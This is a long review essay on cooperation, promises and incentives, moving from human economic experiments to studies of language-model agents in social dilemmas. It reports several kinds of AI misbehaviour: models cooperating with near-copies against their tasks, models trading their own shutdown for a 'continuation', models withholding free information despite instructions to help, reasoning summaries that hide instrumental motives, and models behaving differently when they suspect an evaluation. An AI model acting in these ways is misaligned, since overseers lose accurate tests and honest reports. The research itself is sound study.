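Hoffman and colleagues think we want politicians to count the likely deaths before starting a war, but not the votes they might lose. They would therefore expect us to mind more when a helper checks her own costs than when she checks the benefit to the person she helps. Engeler and Raihani also let subjects check how their actions would affect the other person, and the results were mixed for helping and inconclusive for punishment. People may still make the distinction in ordinary life, but these experiments give little evidence that they do.

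Clearer evidence shows that people discount generosity that might be strategic. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, asked subjects to choose between a generous and a mean way to divide money with someone else. Only some of them knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might affect it. Observers were more willing to trust a subject when they had reliable evidence that she had been generous without knowing about the trust game than when she might have been generous strategically or lied about being generous. Mean subjects lied about their choice when they could, then betrayed the people who trusted them.

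Outside a laboratory, people often have only someone's past conduct to judge by. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, a review of research on how people predict cooperation, reports that a person's decision in one cooperative game indicates what they will do in others. Past decisions therefore help identify people who rarely cooperate, but they don't distinguish Ines from Ruth before the price rise.

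Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments in which subjects who decided quickly cooperated more, and suggest that intuitive cooperation may work as a way of not looking. But a replication by many laboratories, led by Bouwmeester (2017), found no sign that time pressure causes people to cooperate. Among subjects who kept to the time limits, those under pressure contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the others, compared with 15.31 in the original study. However, excluding people who missed the limits can make the two groups different in other ways, and the results with everyone included suggested that this explained the gap. People who help quickly may still be more trustworthy than people who help slowly.

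### Altruism in repeated games

Dreber-Almenberg, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who cooperates in repeated games*, tested whether people who care about others cooperate more. They measured altruism with a dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say, and compared how much subjects gave with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The more generous subjects cooperated more than the others only when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

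Dreber-Almenberg and colleagues conclude that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to maximize their long-term payoffs. They found that neither a dislike of inequality nor a concern for the total payoff explained subjects' common strategies better than a desire for money did. These results support the reductionists' claim that most lasting cooperation responds to incentives, as do the pooled experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe.

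But we should expect the same pattern if some people are like Ines and others are like Ruth. When cooperation benefits both of them, measuring their altruism does little to predict who will cooperate. When it stops benefiting them, only someone with another reason will continue, and generosity did predict cooperation in that case. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people differ as the two wholesalers do, although it also suggests that incentives account for most of the cooperation.

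A dictator game is also an imperfect measure of the motives that matter here, since the person dividing the money has promised nothing. It comes closer to measuring what Sen calls sympathy than what he calls commitment. Ruth might keep all the money and still never break her word to a partner, while someone who gives half to a stranger might be careless about promises. To find out how common Ruth's kind of honesty is, experimenters would have to let subjects make promises and then raise the gain from breaking them.

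### Emotions as commitment devices

The economist Robert Frank tried to explain how people could benefit from motives that sometimes cost them money. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), he argued that emotions such as love commit people to act against their immediate interests. Someone in love stays with her partner when he falls ill or a richer suitor appears. Others can see that she is in love, so they can trust her with plans that would be too risky with a more calculating partner.

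Frank's account avoids a weakness in MacIntosh's reading of Gauthier. People already have the emotions that make them care about fair dealing, so they don't have to acquire that concern by noticing that it would be profitable. The account also explains less admirable commitments. Hoffman and colleagues describe anger as a way of punishing without considering the consequences for oneself, which deters people from wronging someone with a temper. Anger could therefore make Ines start the ruinous price war that Parfit would call irrational.

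Critics object that someone could be in love today and leave tomorrow. If so, evolution could favour people who show love when it attracts a partner and lose it when a better one comes along. Hoffman and colleagues think their own model avoids this problem, because it assumes only that people can't examine the costs while appearing not to. They admit that nobody has shown that people can't learn to display love while counting its costs, and that the evidence fits both models. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) adapts the idea to people who interact only once.

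Frank's account can explain both sets of experiments. Laboratory games usually keep players anonymous, so a player's generous feelings can't attract partners. They can still influence the player's own choices, which may be why generous subjects cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium. In the experiments of Jordan and colleagues, the same feelings might lead someone to help without checking the cost and later return more money. If so, Frank's account explains why uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy without assuming that they planned to earn trust.

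But his account works best for signals that are hard to fake, such as blushing, which few people can do on purpose. Subjects could leave a cost unchecked with one click. They checked less when observers could see them, so some probably used the signal strategically. If observers realised this, it might help explain why Engeler and Raihani found mixed evidence that people trust uncalculating helpers more.

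If Frank is right, a person's emotions can make her cooperation robust even though those emotions evolved because they were useful. He doesn't settle whether she deserves credit for cooperating, and Kant and Arpaly would still disagree about that.

### When a fine changes the reason

A reward or penalty may also weaken the reasons people already had for cooperating, an effect economists call crowding out. If so, a society could not add penalties for people like Ines and expect people like Ruth to stay the same.

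The best-known evidence is a field study published in 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price*. The study looked at parents who collected their children late from day care, so that a teacher had to stay after closing time. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, six of ten private centres in Haifa introduced a fine and later removed it, while the other four served as a comparison. Gneezy and Rustichini recorded late arrivals for four weeks before the fine, which lasted twelve weeks. The number of late parents rose significantly after the fine began and did not fall again after it ended.

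In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe the usual explanation that the fine acted as a price and turned the extra care into something parents could buy. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher late now felt they were paying for her time. When the fine ended, they may have still thought of her time as a service, which was now free.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that a penalty may change what people know. A parent may not know what a centre will do if she is late. Suppose an extra half-hour at work is worth 15 shekels to her, but she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the centre will refuse to take her child back, which would cost her 400. Her expected loss is 20 shekels, so she arrives on time. The centre then introduces a fine of 10 shekels, and she concludes that this is the worst that will happen. Being late now leaves her 5 shekels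 better off. When the fine ends, she gains the full 15, because she has no reason to fear expulsion again.

This parent had always been punctual because of her incentives, not out of concern for the teacher, and the fine corrected her beliefs about those incentives. A parent who had lost her concern for the teacher would behave in exactly the same way, so we cannot determine which explanation is right from the pattern of lateness. An experimenter could distinguish between them by telling parents exactly what would happen if they were late before introducing a fine. If the fine still increased lateness, the information explanation would be much less plausible.

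A French city later fined parents for collecting children late from its day-care centres, and lateness fell, so fines need not have the effect they had in Haifa. The city had involved parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. It also made the fine depend on the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the option of excluding children as a last resort. The explanation may have preserved parents' concern for the staff, or the threat of exclusion may have made lateness too risky. Because the city did all of this at once, the case doesn't show which mattered.

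If fines sometimes crowd out concern for others, Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave has a drawback. A rule that keeps knaves honest may lead honest people to see cheating as something they can pay for. Someone like Ruth would then keep her promise when the price of sound goods rose, but might break it if a fine seemed to let her pay her way out.

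## What language-model agents do when payoffs change

Experimenters can tempt people to defect by paying them, but language-model agents are harder to tempt. In most experiments, a model's points are only numbers in a prompt that it can't spend, and Perrault and Wilder doubt that money would motivate a model even if it had a bank account. Ruth loses money when she passes up 1.5 points, but a model may lose nothing that matters to it, so we learn little from its choice about whether it would resist a real temptation.

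Perrault and Wilder suggest two ways to deal with this. Experimenters can rely on models to act as if points matter in a fictional scenario, perhaps because training has taught them to score well on anything that looks like a test. Or they can train a model to seek an invented currency. Nobody knows yet which approach better predicts what models do in other settings.

### Help for advantage and help for its own sake

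In recent security incidents, OpenAI's models cooperated with one another during training runs, often in ways that lowered an individual agent's chance of completing its own task. The agents may have valued the group's success in itself, which Perrault and Wilder call a terminal preference, or they may have helped for instrumental reasons, because the success of similar agents served their own goals. They may also have found it easy to coordinate because they were near-duplicates.

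To separate such explanations, Perrault and Wilder placed three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, in a fictional environment where agents earn credits by doing tasks. Each agent pays 10 credits a round for upkeep and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. All three models preferred more credits to fewer when nothing else differed, so credits influenced their choices, even if only within the fiction. Each model then faced four kinds of choice.

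| What the choice measures | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How much it values another agent's credits | The other agent gets 40 credits | It gets a number of credits that the experimenters vary |
| Whether it will give up its own survival | The other agent gets 10,000 credits and it shuts down | It gets the 1 credit it needs to survive |
| Whether it will protect the other's survival | The other agent gets the 1 credit it needs to survive | It gets 100 credits and the other shuts down |
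| How much it values the other's preferred tasks | The other agent gets more of the tasks that the model prefers | It keeps more of those tasks for itself |

The last choice uses tasks because a model that helps another agent earn credits may hope to benefit from them later. It has less to gain when the other agent does work it likes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tended to choose data annotation over tutoring, even when that meant giving up some credits.

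The experimenters also varied what the agent knew. In one condition, its future partners would learn its choice, so any extra help was probably instrumental. In another comparison, they described the other agent as either the model's "own continuation" or a "fork" of it. In both cases, they said the other agent had the same weights (the numbers set during training) and the same context. Helping either should be equally useful, so a difference in treatment suggests a terminal preference.

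GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and valued credits for other models less. It usually accepted its own shutdown if its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never did so for a fork. When its choices were public, it gave other agents more credits and more of its preferred tasks, but it was no more willing to shut down for them. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it had other-regarding preferences towards agents it treated as close to itself and helped other agents mainly for instrumental reasons. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

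The comparison between a continuation and a fork is less clear than this conclusion suggests. If the word "continuation" led the model to treat the other agent as its own future self, then accepting shutdown was a kind of self-interest, like Ines saving money for her old age. Perrault and Wilder say that agents may not draw a strict line between themselves and others. The large effect of a single word also suggests that the preference, whatever it was, might not hold under a different prompt.

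Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with nearly every kind of agent. It valued their credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown to help them, and refused to let them shut down. The main exception was an agent that had mostly spent its spare resources on video games, which Fable was more willing to let shut down. Publicity changed its choices little, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of its help to non-instrumental reasons. But in several of these choices, Fable already helped nearly as much as it could, so publicity could not have increased its help much.

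If we count credits as material payoff, Fable's cooperation was incentive-robust over the range the experimenters tried. But it changed in a third condition, where the prompt introduced a simulated evaluation that rewarded each model for its average credits over many runs. Fable then favoured copies of itself over other agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 cooperated less with almost everyone. Ruth's cooperation would be much less robust if she stopped caring about her partner as soon as someone told her that her pay depended on profit.

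Perrault and Wilder also compared the models' behaviour with their stated reasons. GLM 5.3's full reasoning was available, and reputation usually appeared in it when publicity made the model more generous. The providers of the other two models release only summaries of their reasoning. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely appeared in its summaries, so an observer relying on them would have missed an instrumental reason that was evident from its choices.

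They expect current models would behave differently in other settings, and they do not claim these results show that the models have settled characters. They offer the experiment mainly as a method for studying later models with more stable dispositions.

### When a mechanism makes cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues studied which changes to a game, or mechanisms, make agents cooperate. They tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, games in which individual gain conflicts with the common good. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each played every game against every combination of models, first without a mechanism and then with one of four.

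Under repetition, the same agents met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner each round and saw that partner's record. Under mediation, agents could let a third party choose for them according to a plan everyone could read, such as cooperating if both delegated and defecting if only one did. Under contracts, agents could agree to pay each other depending on what they did. In the wholesalers' original game, a contract might require a trader who cheats to pay her partner 1.5 points. Cheating a cooperator would then earn 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating would also be better against a cheat, because the compensation would raise its payoff from 0 to 1.5.

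The table below scales payoffs so that 0 is what agents earn when all defect and 1 is what they earn when all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated selection by repeatedly increasing the share of high-scoring models and reducing the share of low-scoring ones.

| Mechanism | Welfare with equal shares of each model | Welfare after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation with the partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
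| Reputation with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, selection worked as Binmore would expect. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, still cooperated about half the time in most games, and the others exploited it. It earned less than it would have if everyone had defected, so selection drove it out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that could sustain cooperation did well, and welfare rose almost to its maximum. Selection changed only each model's share of the population, so no individual model became more cooperative.

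Incentives alone do not easily explain the gaps between mechanisms. Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can support full cooperation in equilibrium, yet agents did much better under contracts than under reputation. Less capable models often failed to delegate to a good mediator. Under reputation, agents cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although they then had less reason to protect their reputations.

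When the games were repeated, the agents behaved much the same whether the chance of another round was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. These games used the wholesalers' original payoffs, for which the threshold is 0.5, so even an agent as calculating as Ines could have cooperated at all three values. The result therefore doesn't show that the agents ignored the future. To tell an agent like Ines from one like Ruth, the experimenters would have had to test a chance below 0.5.

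The agents' defection is also weaker evidence about their character than it seems, because Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own points. Even an honest person bluffs in poker, since the rules allow it and the other players expect it. An agent that defected may have been selfish, or it may have been following the instruction. The instruction may also explain why the reasons agents gave for cooperating under a mechanism mostly concerned their own payoffs. The results are better evidence of whether mechanisms can make agents cooperate after a user has told them to be selfish.

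Two papers from 2025 attributed some of the defection to reasoning. As Tewolde and colleagues describe them, Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' *Corrupted by Reasoning* found that models trained to reason at length cooperated less than others. In the newer experiments, Gemini 3 Flash defected with or without reasoning, and Qwen3-30B, which has no special training in reasoning, also defected. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that developers may now train nearly all models on text produced by reasoning models. If so, a model could have learned that defecting scores higher and not need to work it out each time.

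A game that tests whether an agent cooperates on principle would give it a moral reason to cooperate and a higher payoff for defecting. Backmann and colleagues designed games like this for *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025). But agents also respond to features of a game that are neither moral reasons nor incentives, which makes any such test harder to interpret.

### Bigger numbers and friendlier words

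Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its incentives unchanged. If the wholesalers' payoffs are all multiplied by ten, the threshold for δ is (30 − 20)/(30 − 10), which is still 0.5. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to test five commercial models. Each model played itself in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original. Across five languages and different personality instructions, this came to 10,000 games.

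The payoffs were penalties in a story about a criminal interrogation. In the original version, each agent received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator received 10. Half the agents read that they were cooperative, and the other half read that they were selfish.

| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale | Effect of "cooperative" instead of "selfish", two smallest scales | Same effect, eight larger scales |
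|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 points | +20.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 points | +22.4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 points | −67.9 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 points | −30.3 points |

An agent that cared only about its own penalties, or about its partner's too, should have ignored the scale, because all the penalties change in proportion. An agent with a fixed commitment might respond to it, however. If Ruth dislikes cheating as much as losing 2 points, she resists the gain of 1.5 points after the price rise. But if all the payoffs are ten times larger, cheating gains her 15 points, so she cheats. A fixed commitment should therefore make cooperation fall as the stakes rise. Grok 4.20 did the opposite, mostly defecting when the numbers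 were tiny and cooperating when they were large. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more at larger scales. Only Qwen3 235B cooperated less, and its decline was slight and mostly among the smallest numbers.

Han and colleagues consider several explanations, including that fractions are rare in training text and that models represent them differently from whole numbers. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

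The personality instructions had an even stranger effect. At least at the smallest scales, every model cooperated more when told it was selfish than when told it was cooperative. Some models may have treated the penalties as rewards. A selfish agent that made this mistake would cooperate, because cooperating would always raise its own score. A cooperative agent would defect, because two agents would get 6 each if both defected and only 2 each if both cooperated. The Chinese and Arabic prompts encouraged the mistake by describing penalties but telling agents to maximize a reward. If so, part of the measured cooperation was only confusion about the rules.

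An agent's strategy is also hard to infer from its moves. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) looked for the familiar strategy that best fits a sequence of moves, such as copying the partner's last move. They call this the agent's "behavioural intention" but warn that it does not reflect genuine intentions or goals. In Han and colleagues' games, most sequences did not clearly match any of four familiar strategies. All five models were also influenced more by their own last move than by their partner's. This limits the effect of a threat to retaliate, which works only if the agent expects its partner to respond to its moves.

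Changing the story around a game can affect cooperation more than changing its payoffs. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares games that an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari had presented either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends seeking a compromise. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 business games and about 296 of 300 games between friends. The corresponding counts were about 10 and 274 for LLaMa-2, and about 26 and 97 for GPT-3.5. These counts are approximate because they were read off published charts, but the gaps for GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 are far too large to be chart-reading errors. The models are also several generations old.

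People respond to such descriptions too. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market. This need not be a mistake. If Ruth learns that her partner is a friend, she has a reason to cooperate that her points do not measure, so the story may change her utility while leaving her material payoff the same. But the GPT-4 results do count against the idea that it had a general commitment to cooperating, since business partners can also make and rely on agreements. A developer who tested it only in stories about friends would have greatly overestimated how much it would cooperate with business partners.

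### Cooperating with a similar agent

Conitzer and Oesterheld's programs cooperated after reading each other's code. Agents usually know much less about one another, but they may know that they tend to make similar choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a figure for their similarity to their partner, from 0 to 100 per cent, and asked them to play a single prisoner's dilemma.

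Similarity can matter even to a selfish agent, depending on how it reasons. Causal decision theory tells an agent to count only the effects of its choice, so it should defect whatever its partner is like. Evidential decision theory tells it to treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar partner will do. Suppose Ines and her partner both intend to cooperate, and there is a probability b that he will switch to cheating if she does. By switching in the original game, she can expect

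3(1 − b) + b = 3 − 2b.

When b is at least 0.5, this is no better than the 2 points from cooperating. After the price rise, b has to be at least 0.6. The thresholds for δ in the repeated game are the same, because in both cases cheating a cooperator has some probability of leading to mutual defection. An evidential reasoner's cooperation with a similar partner can therefore track incentives just as closely as Ines's cooperation with a regular customer.

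When Kundu and colleagues did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the stated similarity rose from 0 to 100 per cent, six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating, completing the change between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, which fits causal reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. The models' written reasoning featured their own payoffs prominently throughout and mostly lacked concern for total welfare. When Kundu and colleagues changed the payoffs, the models they retested mostly changed their choices as a theory of this kind predicts.

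The results so far look like unusually clear incentive-tracking, but a similarity score gives an evidential reasoner a reason to cooperate only if it measures something relevant to her partner's choice. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the score came from, which in some cases was random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised that these scores were irrelevant. Even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the similarity was 100 per cent, although agents that matched on every toss might reasonably suspect a connection. Three of the original nine models cooperated in some games when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

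The same problem appeared with real similarity scores. When Kundu and colleagues measured how often the models gave the same answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the scores were low, and the agents averaged only 1.02 points in the prisoner's dilemma. When the models instead judged their own similarity from each other's answers and explanations to the same questions, they gave higher scores and averaged 1.62 points, compared with 2 for universal cooperation. The models and payoffs were the same in both cases. Someone could exploit an agent that responds to scores this way by sending it a high one.

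### Failing to help when it costs nothing

A prisoner's dilemma can't show whether an agent that defects would help if helping were free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) studied this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, where agents could send each other information without losing it or paying anything. Ten copies of the same model worked on tasks for 20 rounds, and each task required pieces of information that other agents held. Yadav and colleagues told every agent to cooperate and maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks.

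They then tested willingness to help separately from skill. In one version, the system automatically requested whatever each agent needed, so the group's result depended mostly on whether agents answered. In another, it automatically answered every request, so the result depended on whether agents asked for the right pieces and submitted their work.

| Model | Ordinary version, share of best result | With automatic requests | With automatic answers | Requests answered in the ordinary version |
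|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 88% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 108%, including unrequested help |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well when the system answered requests for them but badly when they had to answer themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. In the private reasoning they wrote before acting, agents also sometimes explicitly decided not to help. They had been instructed to help the group, so they can't simply have been obeying a selfish instruction, as agents that defected may have been in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues.

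The conclusion is less certain for o3-mini, which answered 95 per cent of requests in the ordinary version. Its group's result fell from 50 to 17 per cent only after the system began making requests automatically, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests rather than refused to help. The case is clearer for GPT-5-mini, which left more than half of its requests unanswered even in the ordinary version.

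Ordinary self-interest doesn't explain withholding either. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and those that expected others to return favours had some reason to send it. Agents that treated the task as a competition might withhold anyway. Yadav and colleagues found that hiding other agents' progress reduced competitive reasoning in some models, though it sometimes deprived other models of useful information. A small bonus for sharing made the unhelpful models share more, as we would expect from agents that help only when they gain something by it, however little. Such agents would look just like cooperators in any environment that rewarded them slightly for helping.

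The evidence that more capable models cooperate less, as the paper's title suggests, comes mainly from pairs such as o3 and o3-mini. Across all eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested, general capability barely correlated with performance, though eight models are too few to rule out a positive or negative correlation.

### When a model recognises a test

People behave differently when someone is watching, and an agent that suspects a test may do what it thinks the tester wants. Suppose half of all agents always cooperate, and the other half cooperate only when they suspect a test. If the second group suspects a test 20 per cent of the time, an agent that cooperates has about an 83 per cent chance of being one that always does. If the second group suspects a test 90 per cent of the time, the chance is only about 53 per cent. That is barely above the 50 per cent we started with, so we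 would learn almost nothing from seeing the agent cooperate, however large a reward the prompt offered for defecting.

Recognizing a test can also make an agent seem less cooperative than it is. In an obvious prisoner's dilemma, a model may think the tester wants to see whether it can find the best-scoring move. It might then defect in the test but still keep a real agreement, so we can't correct for the effect of recognition by assuming that models always behave better in tests than elsewhere.

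Perrault and Wilder measured how often the models mentioned an evaluation, a simulation or something similar in their reasoning or stated reasons. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 per cent of ordinary responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 per cent. When the prompt said that the situation was an evaluation, the rates were only 46 and 29 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it in 4 of 400 responses across all conditions. A model can therefore have good reason to think it is in a test without mentioning it, especially when researchers can read only a summary of its reasoning. Perrault and Wilder treat the rates as minimums and expect very capable models to recognise an environment as artificial as theirs.

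GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated less when the prompt announced an evaluation, but the same prompt also told it that its reward was the number of credits it accumulated, so either statement could explain the change. A cleaner experiment would use one prompt that announces an evaluation without naming a reward and another that names the reward without announcing an evaluation. Even that would show only how models respond when told about a test, not what they do when they suspect one without being told.

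Perrault and Wilder recommend comparing simple tests with much more realistic settings to find out when behaviour in one predicts behaviour in the other. They also warn against dismissing an agent's behaviour as unreal because it was trying to do what someone expected. Language models constantly infer what people expect, and they will do so outside tests too. If an agent handling Ruth's orders cheats her partner because a business setting seemed to call for it, he still gets a spoiled crate.

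## Whether AI agents should be governed by incentives or by trained commitments

The people who run the marketplace could stop an agent from cheating Ruth's partner by making cheating unprofitable. The people who train the model could try to produce an agent that keeps its agreements even when cheating is profitable.

### The case for incentives

Suppose the wholesalers' market opens to agents built by a dozen companies. Its operators can hold deposits, publish trading records and write contracts, but they can't choose what the agents care about. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde argues that they should change how the agents deal with each other rather than try to change the agents' goals. Moral training and moral instructions help only if developers and users choose to use them, and a trader who wants to cheat will pick an agent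 willing to do so. Mechanisms such as contracts don't depend on anyone's goodwill. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because it aims to make cooperation the best choice even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff.

Models from different developers cooperate at very different rates. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competition and coordination, but their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. If a marketplace relied on one company's agents to cooperate, an update might end that cooperation. The games were stylised,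 so the figures are better evidence that dispositions vary than of how any model would treat a real partner.

Competition can also erode good conduct without anyone intending it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families by ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high reward. They trained each agent only on its own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves relabelled A and B, every model at first earned more than it would have from constant defection, then drifted towards defecting. Developers who train agents to win deals may get the same result. If they avoid such training, customers may move to agents that earn more, much as selection removed GPT-4o from the simulated populations that had no mechanism.

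Hume's advice to design institutions as if everyone were a knave seems sound for a market full of strangers, but it assumes that the designer can write rules for anything a knave might do.

### The case for trained commitments

Suppose a contract forces Ines and her partner to send sound crates, but nobody can verify how carefully they pack them. A sender who packs carefully loses 1 point, and the receiver gains 2. Two self-interested traders will both pack carelessly, so they are back in the prisoner's dilemma the contract was meant to end.

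*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) generalises this example with the theory of incomplete contracts, which economists developed for agreements that can't provide for every future event. A contract has to apply the same rule to all situations that its terms can't distinguish. If the best action differs between those situations, the rule will be wrong in some of them. Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents then lose some welfare under every mechanism available to the designer. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that in some situations no available mechanism makes the best outcome an equilibrium. They accept that the result fails if a contract can cover everything that matters or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. How often real markets meet neither condition is an empirical question, though it is hard to think of a trade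 in which a contract covers everything.

Their remedy is to build agents that value other people's payoffs. Such an agent maximizes

its own points + λ × everyone's points,

where λ measures how prosocial it is. Careful packing costs the sender 1 point and raises the total by 1, so an agent packs carefully if λ is at least 1. A designer can calculate the λ that a given situation requires. After the price rise, shipping a sound crate to a cooperative partner costs Ines 1.5 points and raises the total by only 0.5, so λ has to be at least 3. If cheating were worth 4 points or more, it would no longer lower the total, and no value of λ would stop her. Ruth, who ships because she promised, might hold out longer. Prosocial agents have what Sen calls sympathy, and it does not always do the work of commitment.

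Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden choice of effort. The models could agree on a contract in ordinary language that nobody enforced or one that a program enforced. The table gives average efficiency, where 100 is the best result for the group.

| Contract | Agents told to be selfish | Agents told neither | Agents told to maximize the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
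| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

The last column mainly shows that the models followed instructions. In the first column, selfish agents under an enforced contract mostly made the cooperative move that the program could detect and withheld the effort that it could not. In the version without hidden effort, they came within 16 points of the prosocial agents.

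The middle column is more surprising. Without a contract, four of the five models played as if λ were close to zero. But when they agreed to a contract they knew nobody would enforce, they usually kept it. This looks more like keeping a promise than caring about a partner's points. The models may also have inferred from the negotiation what the experimenters wanted. For most of the models, an instruction to be selfish undid the effect.

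The models also wrote poor contracts. In a simulation of fishing from a shared pond, they set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of the rounds when their contract was provably inefficient. Selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28.2 per cent of rounds, although the program would cut their catch to the limit.

Even a complete contract needs an enforcer that can catch cheats and make them pay. A fine of just over 3 points deters Ines only if the court catches at least half of all cheats. If agents learned to hide spoiled crates so well that the court caught only one cheat in twenty, the fine would have to exceed 30 points, which might be more than an agent owned. An agent strong enough to ignore the court would have no reason to pay any fine. Deals with AI systems have the same limit. Designers write rules for the cases they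 can foresee, so an agent's own reliability matters most in the cases they missed.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is meant to secure this kind of reliability. It leaves most decisions to Claude's judgement but sets a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to keep to these even when it finds an argument for crossing them plausible and can't immediately answer it. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest regardless of its reasoning about why honesty is valuable, and to give priority to not undermining human oversight regardless of its other values. Anthropic's reasons are that people will put clever arguments and false stories to Claude, and that flawed training may have distorted Claude's judgement.

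A model that followed this advice would resemble a trader who leaves the envelope sealed, or McClennen's resolute agent, who does not reopen a question she has settled. Anthropic concedes that a constraint may be wrong in a particular case, and accepts this. Because the hard constraints only forbid actions, Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by declining. Ordinary bargains between agents are different, since an agent that has promised to deliver a crate can't keep its promise by doing nothing. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants, and training may not achieve it.

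### Training the disposition itself

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) tried to train a moral disposition directly. They trained Gemma2-2b, a small model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated.

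In the wholesalers' original game, the utilitarian reward would be 4 when both cooperate, 3 when one does and 2 when neither does, so cooperating always adds 1 and the model never faces a dilemma during training. The deontological reward comes closer to Ruth's rule, because it penalizes the model for cheating a partner who has cooperated but doesn't require it to keep supplying a partner who cheats.

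Tennant and colleagues also trained models to be selfish first and found that moral rewards could undo the selfishness. They then tested their models on four other simple games, and some of the learned behavior carried over. But the utilitarian model kept cooperating even where that lowered the total payoff. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to do what was best for both players, which in training had always meant cooperating.

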